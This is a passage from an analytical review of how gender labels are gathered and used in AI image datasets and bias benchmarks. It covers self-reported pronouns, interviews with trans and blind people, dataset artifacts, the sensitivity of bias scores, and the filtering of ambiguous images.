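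The supplement reports that the team had the companies label the same 70 images three times, and that the answers on pronouns matched perfectly. It does not say whether the people in the pictures supplied the repeated answers, so the score shows that the answers were consistent but does not measure how often observers guess pronouns correctly.

The experiment need not be large. If observers misread 2% of women, a sample of about 750 women would be enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, and the same is true for men. FHIBE has nearly 2,000 people, split fairly evenly between "she" and "he". However, its terms of use, as Hutiri and Hoag summarise them, forbid anyone to infer the gender of the people in it, but allow users to add their own labels. It is unclear whether asking annotators for perceived gender would break the rule, even in a study of how often such guesses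 are wrong.

### Discarding answers that look wrong

Some researchers collect self-reports of gender and then discard some of them. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis that circulated more widely in 2019, repeated a controversial experiment on predicting sexual orientation from faces. Leuner downloaded about 500,000 photographs from dating websites, where users state their own gender and the gender they are looking for. After automatic filtering, reviewers looked at each face next to the stated gender and approved or rejected it, which left 20,910 photographs.

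The reviewers rejected a picture if it was "obvious that the user had mislabelled their own gender". Leuner writes that this happened "quite frequently" but gives no figure. Leuner suggests that some users had little experience with computers or little English, and may have left the website's default setting unchanged. Leuner distinguishes them from people who deliberately present as a gender other than their sex assigned at birth.

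Some users surely list the wrong gender by mistake, plausibly because they never changed a default setting, and others surely state a gender that observers would not guess. But a reviewer who sees a face and the word "male" cannot tell a careless user from a trans man. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 profiles have the wrong setting, and another 50 are correct but show someone whose gender observers would guess wrongly. Rejecting all 150 removes the mistakes, but it also removes everyone whose appearance and stated gender differ. The remaining labels match perceived gender perfectly because the reviewers rejected every profile where the two differed.

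Those 50 people are the most important in the set for a test of misgendering. A researcher who suspects clerical errors can ask the users to confirm their answers or, if that is impossible, keep the doubtful profiles and report results with and without them. The number of rejected profiles would also have been useful as a rough upper limit on how often stated and perceived gender differ on such websites.

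The Sony team, by contrast, accepted stated pronouns as given, so FHIBE probably contains a few clerical errors that nobody can find.

### Who answers, and who can afford to

People who state their gender for a public image set are not a random sample. FHIBE's participants had to be adults, pass a short English test and agree to the publication of their photographs. Residents of mainland China and of the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. More than half of the images show people under 30. The photographs are also easier for software to process than web pictures, since people tend to stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame.

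Self-report alone does not produce enough data on people outside the gender binary. Participants appear 10,941 times in FHIBE's photographs. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists 5,037 appearances with the pronoun "she" and 5,825 with "he", so at least 79 have neither. At the average of 5.5 appearances per person, that would be about 14 people, including any who preferred not to say. If a model misgendered half of 14 people, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 26 percentage points. The supplement's tables of accuracy by pronoun compare only "she" and "he".

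Participants may also conceal their gender to protect themselves. Hutiri and Hoag warn that stated pronouns can expose people to discrimination in some countries, and note that participants could limit this risk by choosing a category that was acceptable in their circumstances. A trans woman who would be in danger if others knew she was trans may therefore answer "he" or "prefer not to say". Her label is then self-reported but does not record her identity, and this will happen most often where being trans is most dangerous.

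Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. If someone withdraws, Sony deletes their pictures, tells users to delete the old version of the dataset and tries to find a replacement with similar pronouns, age and ancestry. A replacement should be fairly easy to find for a young man from Kenya who uses "he", but there may be none for someone who uses neither "he" nor "she". Because that group is so small, its scores could change noticeably when a single person leaves.

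## Interviews and surveys with people whose images get labelled

Researchers have used interviews and surveys to find out what people think about having their gender inferred from a photograph, which self-reported labels don't record. The three main studies cover products, namely software that classifies faces, image descriptions for blind people, and image generators. In none of them did researchers ask about labels in a bias study, so only some of the complaints apply to research image sets.

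### Who took part

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 transgender people by phone. Several were non-binary, and three worked in technology. The researchers found them through Facebook groups, professional contacts and fliers in community centres. They described uses of automatic gender recognition in marketing, security and robots, then asked people to imagine the software getting their gender right or wrong. Nobody experienced such a system during the study, so the answers are predictions.

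All 13 participants had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to users. But the sample was small and wasn't random, so some trans people may still see a benefit. If one in ten did, a random sample of 13 would include none of them about a quarter of the time.

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud for people who are blind or have low vision. Seventeen were people of colour, 11 were not cisgender, and three were both. The interviews covered experiences of misrepresentation, use of pictures on social media, interest in other people's appearance, preferred wording, and descriptions written by AI. The participants both appear in pictures and depend on descriptions of pictures, so they know the problems with descriptions that say too much or too little. Bennett recruited them through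 leaders of activist groups, and the researchers expect they were more open about identity, and perhaps more aware of bias in AI, than a random sample.

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 35 non-cisgender people about image generators and interviewed four of them. They asked what harm the generators might do in commercial use and how satisfactory seven possible fixes would be. All the respondents were somewhat familiar with AI, 30 were white, and 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia. Nobody was paid, and none of the four interviewees was a trans woman. Thirty-three respondents could think of undesirable outcomes for non-cisgender people, but they had already been told that the survey was about potential harm.

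Samples like these can reveal objections that researchers had not considered, and the reasons for them, but not how common those objections are among trans or blind people in general.

### Wrong labels

Hamidi and colleagues asked interviewees whether misgendering by software would be worse than misgendering by a person. Seven thought it would be worse, three the same, and three better. Much of the disagreement depended on how much authority they gave the machine. One man said that a computer's mistake would feel like a precise mathematical analysis of him rather than somebody's uncertain impression. Two others said they would conclude that the technology was flawed and blame its designers.

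Studies a few years later included people who had experienced such mistakes. In the survey for *MisgenderMender* (2024), a study of ways to detect and correct misgendering in text, about a quarter of 33 gender-diverse respondents had experienced misgendering in AI-generated content. Some of Bennett's participants had used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that describes photographs and sometimes guesses age and gender. One, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried it on several pictures of themselves. The app described a 35-year-old woman in some and a 50-year-old man in others, which the participant found both funny and frustrating. Another participant, a cisgender woman, let her child and friends play with the app and enjoyed its mistakes about age.

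People who are often misread seem to find errors more harmful. Nine of the 11 participants who were not cisgender said that misrepresentation by other people had affected them particularly badly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. An average error rate gives every mistake the same weight, so it does not reflect this difference.

A related complaint concerns image generators, although their pictures show no real person whom a label could misdescribe. Ungless and colleagues had six annotators examine 984 pictures from DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. About 12% of the pictures for prompts with "trans" or "transgender" contained nudity, significantly more than for prompts that named a man, woman or person without mentioning trans status. The generators also often gave transgender women features usually regarded as masculine. One such picture may resemble a real person,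 but a generator that produces little else misrepresents the group. The generators date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

The distress interviewees described arises when a product shows someone a wrong label or acts on it. People in a research image set usually never see the labels they were given, but a wrong label can still reach people if a company trains a product on the set.

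### Labels given without asking

Four of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed objected that automatic gender recognition works without consent. One recalled an electronic billboard that crashed and revealed a program estimating the age and gender of passers-by.

This objection applies even when the label is correct. Another interviewee saw no reason to establish a stranger's gender except to use the right pronouns. Several feared that software could expose people as trans, which could put their jobs or safety at risk. More accurate software would not remove that danger and might increase it.

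Of the three complaints, this one applies most directly to research, because almost nobody whose photograph researchers found through a web search agreed to a gender label. Hamidi and colleagues mention a collection of transgender faces that researchers took from people's online videos without their knowledge. One of the technologists they interviewed said that developers should consider where their pictures come from and which categories they use.

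Consent is hard to reconcile with the demand for better data. Respondents to the survey by Ungless and colleagues preferred training on more pictures of non-cisgender people over any other fix, but some worried that a labelled collection of pictures of a vulnerable group would be dangerous. Ungless and colleagues share their own annotated pictures only on request, because somebody could use them to build software that identifies non-cisgender people. Asking participants directly, as Sony did for FHIBE, answers the objection about consent, but some of this danger remains.

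### Labels that nobody can correct

Two interviewees told Hamidi and colleagues that they tolerate mistakes by humans more easily than mistakes by machines because, as one put it, "people you can correct". A passer-by can't correct a billboard that classifies people by gender, and may not know that they have been classified.

Put this way, the complaint applies only to deployed products, because people don't encounter research labels in daily life. Researchers can still offer corrections, as Hall and colleagues do through a form for VisoGender, but the form helps only people who discover that their picture is in the dataset.

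### Whether to mention gender at all

When describers can't find out how a person identifies, 24 of Bennett's 25 participants preferred that they describe what is visible and leave the reader to interpret it. Such a description might mention long hair and a green coat instead of "a woman". When describers know the person or can ask, participants wanted them to use the person's own words, and accepted a gender listed on a social media profile as a substitute for asking.

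The agreement was less complete than the figure suggests. A few trans and non-binary participants wanted descriptions to name their gender correctly, because they found that affirming. Two participants argued that sighted describers who assume someone's gender should say what they assumed, since leaving it out withholds information from blind readers. During an online argument, an activist had told one blind man that he was behaving like a typical man talking to a woman, but he hadn't known she was a woman. Participants also worried that mentioning gender in every description would make it more prominent than it is to someone glancing at the picture.

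The right amount of detail also depends on where the picture appears. Microsoft describes research by Stangl in which blind and low-vision people wanted more detail about the setting in a news photograph, but might want to know a person's perceived gender on a social media or dating site. Participants in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of the description app Be My AI, appreciated details of appearance and identity, including words such as "woman" and "man". The app sometimes got gender wrong and sometimes wrote only "a person".

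Neutral wording also divides people when nobody needs a picture described. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports that non-binary participants disagreed about ChatGPT's responses to prompts about a "person". Some liked the neutrality, and others thought that the responses overlooked people like them. Image generators that ignored gender words drew similar objections. Ungless and colleagues asked respondents to rate each possible fix from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

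| Possible fix | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Train on more images of non-cisgender people | 5.3 |
| Change nothing | 3.5 |
| Warn that the picture might be offensive | 3.0 |
| Ignore non-cisgender terms but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
| Ignore non-cisgender terms and tell the user | 2.7 |
| Ignore all gender terms | 2.5 |
| Ignore non-cisgender terms | 2.0 |

Many respondents said ignoring the terms would erase them. Some thought a warning implied that being trans was offensive, although others would accept one as a stopgap.

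These disagreements matter for how a study scores captions. If "person" never counts as an error, as in the test by Xiang and colleagues, a model could get a perfect score by never mentioning gender, even though some blind users would find its captions less useful.

Bennett's participants also disagreed about whether companies should release AI descriptions of people's race, gender and disabilities. Six were in favour, nine wanted companies to deal with bias first, and ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate at all. Nearly all (24) wanted people to control how AI describes them and to be able to opt in or out.

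### Letting people correct the label

In *Fairness Through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) propose letting users correct a gender-recognition system's output. They observe that a person who misgenders someone can be told so and reconsider, whereas current software doesn't allow this. They accept that allowing corrections makes the system less autonomous, but consider it fairer.

The proposal addresses the complaint about labels that nobody can correct, but does less for the other two, because the software still guesses before the person has agreed to it and the person still sees the wrong guess. If the user has to confirm the answer anyway, the guess adds little. One person Hamidi and colleagues interviewed suggested that technology should "just ask" for pronouns, and another wanted it to use names instead. Hamidi and colleagues recommend telling users in advance that a system will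 gender them, letting them decline, and letting them define and later change their own entry.

Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish people whom a system has put in the wrong category from people who reject such categories altogether. They leave the second group aside, because none of the system's categories would be right for them.

Corrections also take work, and the people whom software misreads most often would have to do most of it. One of Bennett's participants dreaded having to fix the description after every upload. Another pointed out that a blind reader who first hears a wrong description has to unlearn it. Storing corrections could be risky, because anyone who saw that the software guessed "man" and the user answered "woman" might infer that the user is trans. Some participants who had not disclosed their gender publicly wanted to choose who could read which description.

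Such records would let researchers compare guesses from appearance with people's own answers. They would not give a reliable error rate, however, because many people would never bother to correct a mistake and others would not feel safe doing so.

### Google and Microsoft withdraw gender labels

Suppliers can also stop providing gender labels, as Google did in February 2020 for Cloud Vision, a service that attaches descriptive words to customers' pictures. According to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, the service has since returned words such as "person" in place of "man" and "woman". Google's reason was that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance. The company introduced new labelling models in 2020 and 2024, but the release notes, which run to December 2024, record no return of gendered labels.

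Microsoft followed in June 2022, announcing in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its Face service would stop estimating gender, age, emotion, hair and make-up. New customers lost access to these estimates at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft gave a different reason from Google's, emphasising that customers could misuse the estimates to stereotype people, discriminate against them or deny them services. The announcement was still on its website in 2026 with no notice of a reversal, which suggests that the policy still stands.

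Microsoft made an exception for "controlled accessibility scenarios" and named Seeing AI as an example. A year earlier, the app's guesses about gender had frustrated some of Bennett's participants. The exception makes sense for blind users who want the information, but the people in the pictures still have no say in how they are labelled.

Both withdrawals apply only to particular services, so newer models can still use gendered words when they describe a picture, as Be My AI does. Removing the word "woman" from a service's output also doesn't make the service equally accurate for women and men.

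## Experiments on what gender labels pick up besides the person

In widely used image sets, software can guess a person's gender label more often than chance even after researchers cover the person. Men and women in these sets tend to appear in different places, with different objects and at different distances from the camera. A gender artifact is any visual feature of an image set that correlates with its gender labels, whether in the person or the surroundings.

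### Guessing the label with the person hidden

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for such features in COCO and Open Images. They took gender labels from captions for COCO and from MIAP for Open Images. They removed part of the information from every image, trained a classifier to predict "male" or "female" from what was left, and tested it on new images altered in the same way. If the classifier beats chance, something in the remaining information correlates with the label.

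They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image labelled "female" a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen image labelled "male". Suppose three female images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two male images score 0.5 and 0.2. The female image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, even if most of the images show men.

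| What the classifier received | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% | – |
| The background, with the person blacked out along their outline | 79.6% | – |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| The person's outline and nothing else | 74.8% | – |
| The rectangle and nothing else | 58.0% | 62.2% |
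| A list of the objects in the image | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| The image's average red, green and blue values | 58.0% | 59.1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the classifier had only three numbers for each image. Meister and colleagues suggest that many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are light-skinned and close to the camera. The rectangle alone is also informative, because people labelled female fill 18% of the picture on average in COCO's training images and people labelled male fill 13%.

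Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the objects that best predicted "male", and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were among those that best predicted "female". Ties and handbags are also part of how a person presents, so not all of these objects are just surroundings. No particular object is essential, since the AUC was still 58.0% with ten of COCO's 80 object types chosen at random.

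The appendix to an earlier version, *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), rules out several technical explanations. The researchers got similar results when they used equal numbers of men and women, covered people in white instead of black, or started from a network trained on pictures without people. Hiding only the face barely changed the AUC on COCO, which was still 92.0%. The artifacts appear in more than one dataset, since a classifier trained on COCO with rectangles over the people reached 60.7% on Open Images.

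### What a predicted "gender" refers to

Meister and colleagues conclude that a gender classifier's output is a nearly incoherent concept. It may represent "the gender expression of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella" rather than that of the person in the picture. When a captioning model writes "man" for a photograph of a distant skateboarder, the word may likewise reflect who usually skateboards.

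The experiments show that the scene contains enough information for such guesses, but not that an ordinary classifier relies on it. The researchers trained a new classifier for each kind of alteration, so the one trained only on backgrounds had to use them. When the person was visible, removing the background lowered the AUC by less than one point. The conclusion is therefore most convincing for images in which the person is small, hidden or hard to read.

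Meister and colleagues also examined a method meant to make a model blind to gender by deleting the revealing parts of an image. They found that 76.8% of the deleted pixels came from the background, and they argue that such methods destroy information a model needs to recognise objects. However, the background takes up most of a typical COCO image, so a randomly placed mask would have given a similar percentage. The 70.8% in the table is a stronger argument against these methods, because covering the whole person still leaves a good clue to the label.

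### Bias scores without any bias towards people

If scenes correlate with gender labels, a program can get a high bias score without responding to gender. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Balancing the Picture* with a program that only counts words. They replaced gendered words in COCO's captions with neutral ones and had the program search for captions similar to each query. A query about a person on a skateboard returns other skateboarding captions, most of which belong to photographs of men.

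On a set with equal numbers of men and women, the program, whose input contains no people or gendered words, had a MaxSkew@100 of 0.18. CLIP scored 0.19 and a random ranking 0.07. CLIP's score is therefore not evidence that it responds to people's gender, though it may well do so.

Smith and colleagues then used an image-editing model to produce a male and a female version of the person in each of 3,973 COCO photographs, leaving the background unchanged. Five CLIP-type models had MaxSkew@25 scores between 0.23 and 0.29 on the original photographs and between 0.22 and 0.24 on the edited pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the measured bias, and most of the difference between models, came from the scenes. But the fall was modest (CLIP went from 0.27 to 0.23), and even a random ranking scores above zero on this measure (0.14 on a smaller balanced set).

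### Altering the background and measuring again

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested how much such features affect the scores of newer models. They used FACET, MIAP, PHASE and COCO-gender (COCO images with annotators' labels). They first repeated the classifier experiment on equal numbers of men and women and reported accuracy instead of AUC. Using the objects, the classifiers guessed the label correctly for 71 to 81% of images, compared with 58 to 66% using the background and 56 to 68% using the colours. Lighting was close to useless except in PHASE, where accuracy was 60%.

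PHASE had the highest accuracy for all four features, although its annotators saw only a crop of each person. These correlations therefore can't come mainly from annotators guessing gender from the setting. Photographs of men and women on the web probably do differ in these features.

#### The scores and the controls

The researchers then made small changes to the images and recalculated each model's bias score. They blacked out a random 10, 20 or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness.

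For six models that write text, they used 81 questions about personality, skills and jobs, such as "Is this person selfish?", with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". The score, called YGap, is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. For five CLIP-type models, they used MaxSkew@1000 on neutral queries such as "a photo of a doctor". The effect of a change is

Δ = 100 × |original score − new score| / |original score|.

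Brightness served as a control, because it hardly correlates with gender in three of the four sets. As a second control, people judged the gender of the person in strongly altered images, and their answers matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time. The researchers also left out models whose original YGap was below half a percentage point, because a trivial change in those models would produce a very large Δ.

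The table gives the largest Δ for any model and image set at the weakest level of each change.

| Change to the image | Models that write text | CLIP-type models |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 6% | 3% |
| Colour | 23% | 1% |
| 10% of objects blacked out | 49% | 22% |
| Background slightly blurred | 175% | 43% |

#### What a change of 175% amounts to

The 175% figure is for mPLUG-Owl3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on COCO-gender. Its YGap was −0.92 percentage points, meaning it answered "yes" slightly more often for women. After the blurring, it was −2.53 points. The gap nearly tripled but grew by only 1.6 points. If the model had started at −20 points, the same change would have given a Δ of 8%.

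A change of 1.6 points is small but more than noise, since changing the brightness moved the same score by less than 0.1 points. The published scores also appear to be averages over all the questions, with plus and minus signs kept. If so, a model that answers "yes" more often for women as nurses and for men as engineers could score near zero, and larger changes on individual questions could cancel out.

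The 43% comes from the smallest version of CLIP in the test, on PHASE. Its average MaxSkew rose from 0.18 to 0.25. That is roughly equivalent to the more common gender making up 64% of the top 1,000 images instead of 60%. (These averages imply a rise of 38%, so the researchers probably calculated Δ for each query before averaging.)

Δ also leaves out the direction of the change. For all five CLIP-type models on all four image sets, blacking out 10% of the objects lowered the average skew, while slightly blurring the background raised it. Objects therefore seem to have added to the measured bias, while backgrounds seem to have reduced it, perhaps because a model relies more on the person when the setting is blurred.

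The results from Hirota and colleagues support the conclusion that scores on current tests reflect both actual gender bias and responses to "spurious features". The researchers go further and conclude that the tests reflect those responses and not actual gender bias. But if backgrounds had created most of the skew, blurring them should have reduced it.

#### Rankings and advice

Small changes can also reorder the models. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased to the second most biased of the ranked models when the researchers blacked out objects. But its original rank was uninformative, because its YGap of 0.65 points was so close to the 0.68 and 0.72 of the next two models.

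Hirota and colleagues consider it practically impossible to build an image set without any gender artifacts, because nobody can label and balance every feature. They advise researchers to report each bias score together with its sensitivity to changes in features such as objects and backgrounds. They also suggest combining the two as

β = bias × (1 + αΔ),

where α sets how heavily to penalise an unstable score.

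The first part of this advice is sound and easy to follow, since blurring a background takes no new labels. The combined score is less convincing. In their example, the researchers call a model with a YGap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% "more reliably unbiased" than one with 0.03 and 50%. A 10% change puts the first model between 0.045 and 0.055, and a 50% change puts the second between 0.015 and 0.045. The second model is therefore never more biased than the first, and β ranks it worse only if α is above 2. Reporting the change in percentage points, with its direction, would avoid penalising models for having little bias to begin with.

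All the text-writing models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers note that larger ones may respond differently.

### Descriptions without gender words

Text has a similar problem. Many of the blind people Bennett and colleagues interviewed preferred descriptions of visible features when a person's gender is unknown. A program that searches captions for "man" and "woman" treats such descriptions as neutral. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) tested whether readers also see them as neutral. In its main experiment, participants rated written phrases, not pictures of people.

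The researchers recruited 320 people in the United States and kept the 304 who passed enough attention checks. Participants rated phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" on a scale from 1 to 7, according to how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has that feature. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one of the three, so nobody compared the genders directly. The researchers collected 14,706 ratings of 316 phrases.

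Participants associated 53% of the phrases significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. They agreed most about women and least about non-binary people, for whom there may be no widely shared idea of a typical appearance. A caption that replaces "a man" with "a person with a chiseled jawline" therefore still suggests a man to many readers, although a word-list test would count it as neutral.

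The 53% depends on the choice of phrases. Fifty of them came from people asked which features made someone in a picture look like a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Among these, phrases rated high for women tended to be rated low for men (a correlation of −0.61). Among phrases from novels, the two ratings had a weak positive correlation (0.27). Participants also saw each phrase without context, and rated what people would say rather than what they themselves believed.

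### Is the scene a nuisance or part of gender?

In Hirota and colleagues' diagram, gender affects the model's output both directly and through the background. They count only the direct effect as gender bias, which assumes that a researcher can separate a person's gender from the settings in which men and women usually appear.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject that kind of assumption, though they write about decisions such as university admissions rather than pictures. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to its graduate programmes. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to departments with few places for the number of applicants. In a standard causal analysis, researchers treat the choice of department as a separate step and look for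 a "direct" effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means, socially, to be a woman or a man, so a researcher who holds them all constant is no longer studying the social category that makes discrimination wrong. On this view, a collection that shows women in kitchens and men on sports fields reveals part of what gender means in the society where the pictures were taken.

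Experiments show that people, too, infer gender from surroundings. In *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, Brielmann, Gaetano and Stolarova (2015) showed 228 students drawings of adults with short hair and loose clothes. The students mostly answered "male", but the lead of "male" over "female" narrowed by 32 percentage points when a child stood beside the same figure. They answered "I don't know" only 6 to 8% of the time. In *Red background color biases gender categorization of human faces*, Chen, Nakamura and Watanabe (2023) tested 25 Japanese students and found that a red background shifted their judgements of ambiguous faces towards "female".

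The effect is much weaker when the face is clear. In *Face detection in contextual scenes*, Prunty, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) placed male and female faces in pictures of men's and women's clothing shops. Sixty participants identified the sex correctly 98.7% of the time when the face matched the shop and 98.4% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They took 24 milliseconds longer when the face did not match the shop.

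These experiments show that observers use a scene as evidence of gender, but not that the scene is part of an individual's gender, since standing next to a child doesn't change a man's gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is more persuasive about how a collection of photographs portrays women as a group than about the label on any one photograph.

#### Two designs for an image set

The two views lead to different image sets and can give very different scores. Suppose a model writes "athlete" for 80% of people on sports fields and 10% of people in kitchens, regardless of gender. In a collection of everyday photographs, 70% of the men and 30% of the women are on sports fields, and everyone else is in a kitchen. The model writes "athlete" for 59% of the men (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10) and 31% of the women (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 10), a gap of 28 points. If a researcher selects images so that equal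 shares of men and women are on sports fields, the gap is zero.

Researchers who want to exclude the scene's influence will prefer the second figure, which shows that the model does not respond to the person's gender presentation. They can do the matching by selecting photographs or, as Smith and colleagues did, by editing the person. Editing introduces the stereotypes of the model that makes the edits. Smith and colleagues warn that their editing model might put women in pink and give men beards, and they had to drop the words "feminine" and "masculine" from many instructions because the results were unusable. A matched set also can't reveal that women rarely appear as athletes in the first place.

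A researcher who regards the scene as part of how society presents gender wants the 28-point figure, because that is the pattern people will see in the captions. This design keeps everyday scenes in their natural proportions, but researchers still need to record each scene to tell whether the model reacts to people or to sports fields. Meister and colleagues recommend reporting results by type of scene as well as by gender. They do not consider every artifact harmful, and suggest deciding case by case, with the people affected, which to remove.

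One image set can serve both purposes if its creators label the scenes and leave the matching to users. The main obstacle is size. COCO-gender has 1,568 images of women once pictures of several people are removed. Dividing these into 20 types of scene would leave an average of 78 per type, and an accuracy of 80% on 78 images has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points.

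## Clear-cut images compared with ambiguous ones

After balancing the scenes in an image set, a researcher still has to decide what to do with images of people whose gender observers can't tell or don't agree on. Many researchers discard these images and keep only the clear-cut ones, which observers readily and unanimously assign to one gender. This makes the test tidier, but a model may treat women and men most differently on the discarded images.

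### What a study gains from clear-cut images

Annotators rarely disagree about clear-cut images, so a second team would label them almost identically. The bias score would therefore not depend on who did the labelling, whereas it did for the invented engineers.

A model's mistakes are also easier to interpret when the images are clear-cut. If a model writes "he" about someone every observer takes for a woman, it has failed at something people find easy, and researchers can look for a cause, such as an occupational stereotype. If half the observers would also have said "he", the caption may be a reasonable reading of the picture.

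Clear-cut images also allow smaller samples, because a model's results on them vary less. To measure an accuracy of about 95% to within three percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 200 images per group. If ambiguous images lower the accuracy to 70%, the researcher needs about 900 per group for the same precision.

### What the filter can hide

Discarding unclear images narrows the range of people in the test. It is more likely to remove women with short hair, men with long hair and workers in protective clothing than people who look conventional. This makes the remaining images more stereotyped. If every woman in the set has long hair, a model that has learned only to associate long hair with women will classify them all correctly. The test also doesn't show how the model handles images in which a person's gender is unclear.

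In an invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men have stated their own gender, and a captioning model describes a photograph of each. For both groups, 90% of the photographs are clear and 10% are ambiguous. In the clear photographs, the model gets the gender wrong equally often for women and men, but in the ambiguous ones it uses "he" much more often than "she".

| Photographs | Errors, women | Errors, men | Gap |
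|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 18 of 900 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 0 points |
| Ambiguous | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 points |
| All | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 4 points |

A researcher who keeps only the clear photographs finds no gap, while the full set shows a gap of 4 points. Dropping the ambiguous photographs removes 50 of the 68 errors on women. The overall gap also depends on the share of photographs that are ambiguous, and would be 16 points if that share were 40%. Reporting results for clear and ambiguous photographs separately avoids this problem and doesn't require a very large sample. With 100 ambiguous photographs per group, the 95% margin of error on their 40-point gap is about 11 points.

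The example works only because the people stated their gender. Annotators could not have supplied correct answers for the ambiguous photographs, which is a practical reason to leave such images out of tests of gendered words. This reason is weaker when the task is to name an occupation. The correct answer for a masked surgeon is "surgeon" regardless of gender, so the researcher can score the answer and report people of unclear gender as a third group.

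### A filter applied to three million pictures

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used a filter of this kind to study which gender appears in generated images when the prompt doesn't specify one. They wrote 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, starting with gender-neutral words such as "a person" or "a colleague". Five generators each made 200 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,217,000.

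A detection program found the people in the pictures, and InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, labelled each person "female", "male" or "unclear/cannot tell". The researchers discarded pictures that showed nobody, both a man and a woman, or only people of unclear gender. If a generator had fewer than 100 usable pictures left for a prompt, they also dropped that prompt for that generator. They kept 2,293,295 pictures, or 71%.

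The rule about unclear gender removed 302,829 pictures, about 9% of the total. The published totals imply that, after applying all the rules, the researchers kept 94% of the pictures of occupations but only 62% of the pictures of activities.

Girrbach and colleagues inspected a sample of the 302,829 pictures to see whether some showed people who would be perceived as non-binary. They found people who were tiny, blurred, or hidden by shadow or clothing, along with infants, isolated body parts and non-human creatures. These pictures lack gender cues, so leaving them out is reasonable in a study of which gender the pictures show.

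In another check, the researchers added "nonbinary" to the model's options. InternVL2-8B chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, or about one in 17,000. This figure measures how rarely the model uses the label, not how many people looked androgynous. The researchers had tested the model's accuracy on 229 VisoGender photographs, and it matched the annotators' labels on 228. The annotators had labelled everyone masculine or feminine, so the test doesn't measure how well the model recognises any other appearance.

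Girrbach and colleagues' filter removed many pictures with missing cues, but it also left an unknown number with conflicting cues under one of the two labels. For example, if InternVL2-8B labels a short-haired figure in overalls "male", the picture stays in the set and counts as a picture of a man.

### When researchers generate the people

Researchers who test models on generated images of people can choose each person's gender in advance. For GenderBias-VL, Xiao and colleagues used ChatGPT to write five prompts for each subject, such as "a female chief executive", and an image generator to make 20 pictures from each prompt. They then used an editing model to change the person's gender, with instructions such as "turn her into a male". The gender labels came from the prompt for the original picture and from the instruction for the edited one. The researchers kept a pair only if CLIP's classifications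 matched both labels.

The two pictures share most of their details, so the comparison is well controlled. But the filter favours edits that change the person's appearance drastically. If the editing model turns a long-haired woman into a long-haired man whom CLIP still classifies as female, the filter discards the pair. The team seems to have run short of usable pairs even though it made 100 for each subject. With up to 20 pairs for each combination of 177 occupations and two genders, the set could have held 7,080 pairs, but it has 5,924.

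Xiao and colleagues also built a version without visible gender cues. They greyed out the person and put the gender in the question, asking for "the female's" or "the male's" occupation. This let them measure the model's response to gender without showing anyone with a stereotyped look. In 10 of the 15 open models, the average bias was smaller in this version than when only the picture showed the gender.

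Generated people can look stereotyped even when the researchers don't use the prompt as the label. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) used DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 to generate pictures of groups of workers, such as geologists. They wrote the prompts in English and in German, with the German using either the masculine plural traditionally used for mixed groups or a pair form that names both men and women. The three researchers independently classified each figure as male, female or unknown.

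Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They attribute this mainly to the figures' stereotyped looks. In DALL-E's pictures, for example, women had long hair and wore skirts and heels, while men had beards and wore suits. In the published counts, only eight of about 2,440 figures have no male or female label. Labelling mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the main result, that the pair form produced more women in technical occupations. In FLUX.1's pictures, women's share rose from 17% with the masculine form to 47% with the pair form.

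A few generated figures combined features usually associated with men and with women. Böckling and colleagues think these were probably generation errors, not attempts at diversity. They may be right, but many real people also combine such features. High agreement on the generated figures is therefore weak evidence of how well the same annotators would agree on everyday photographs.

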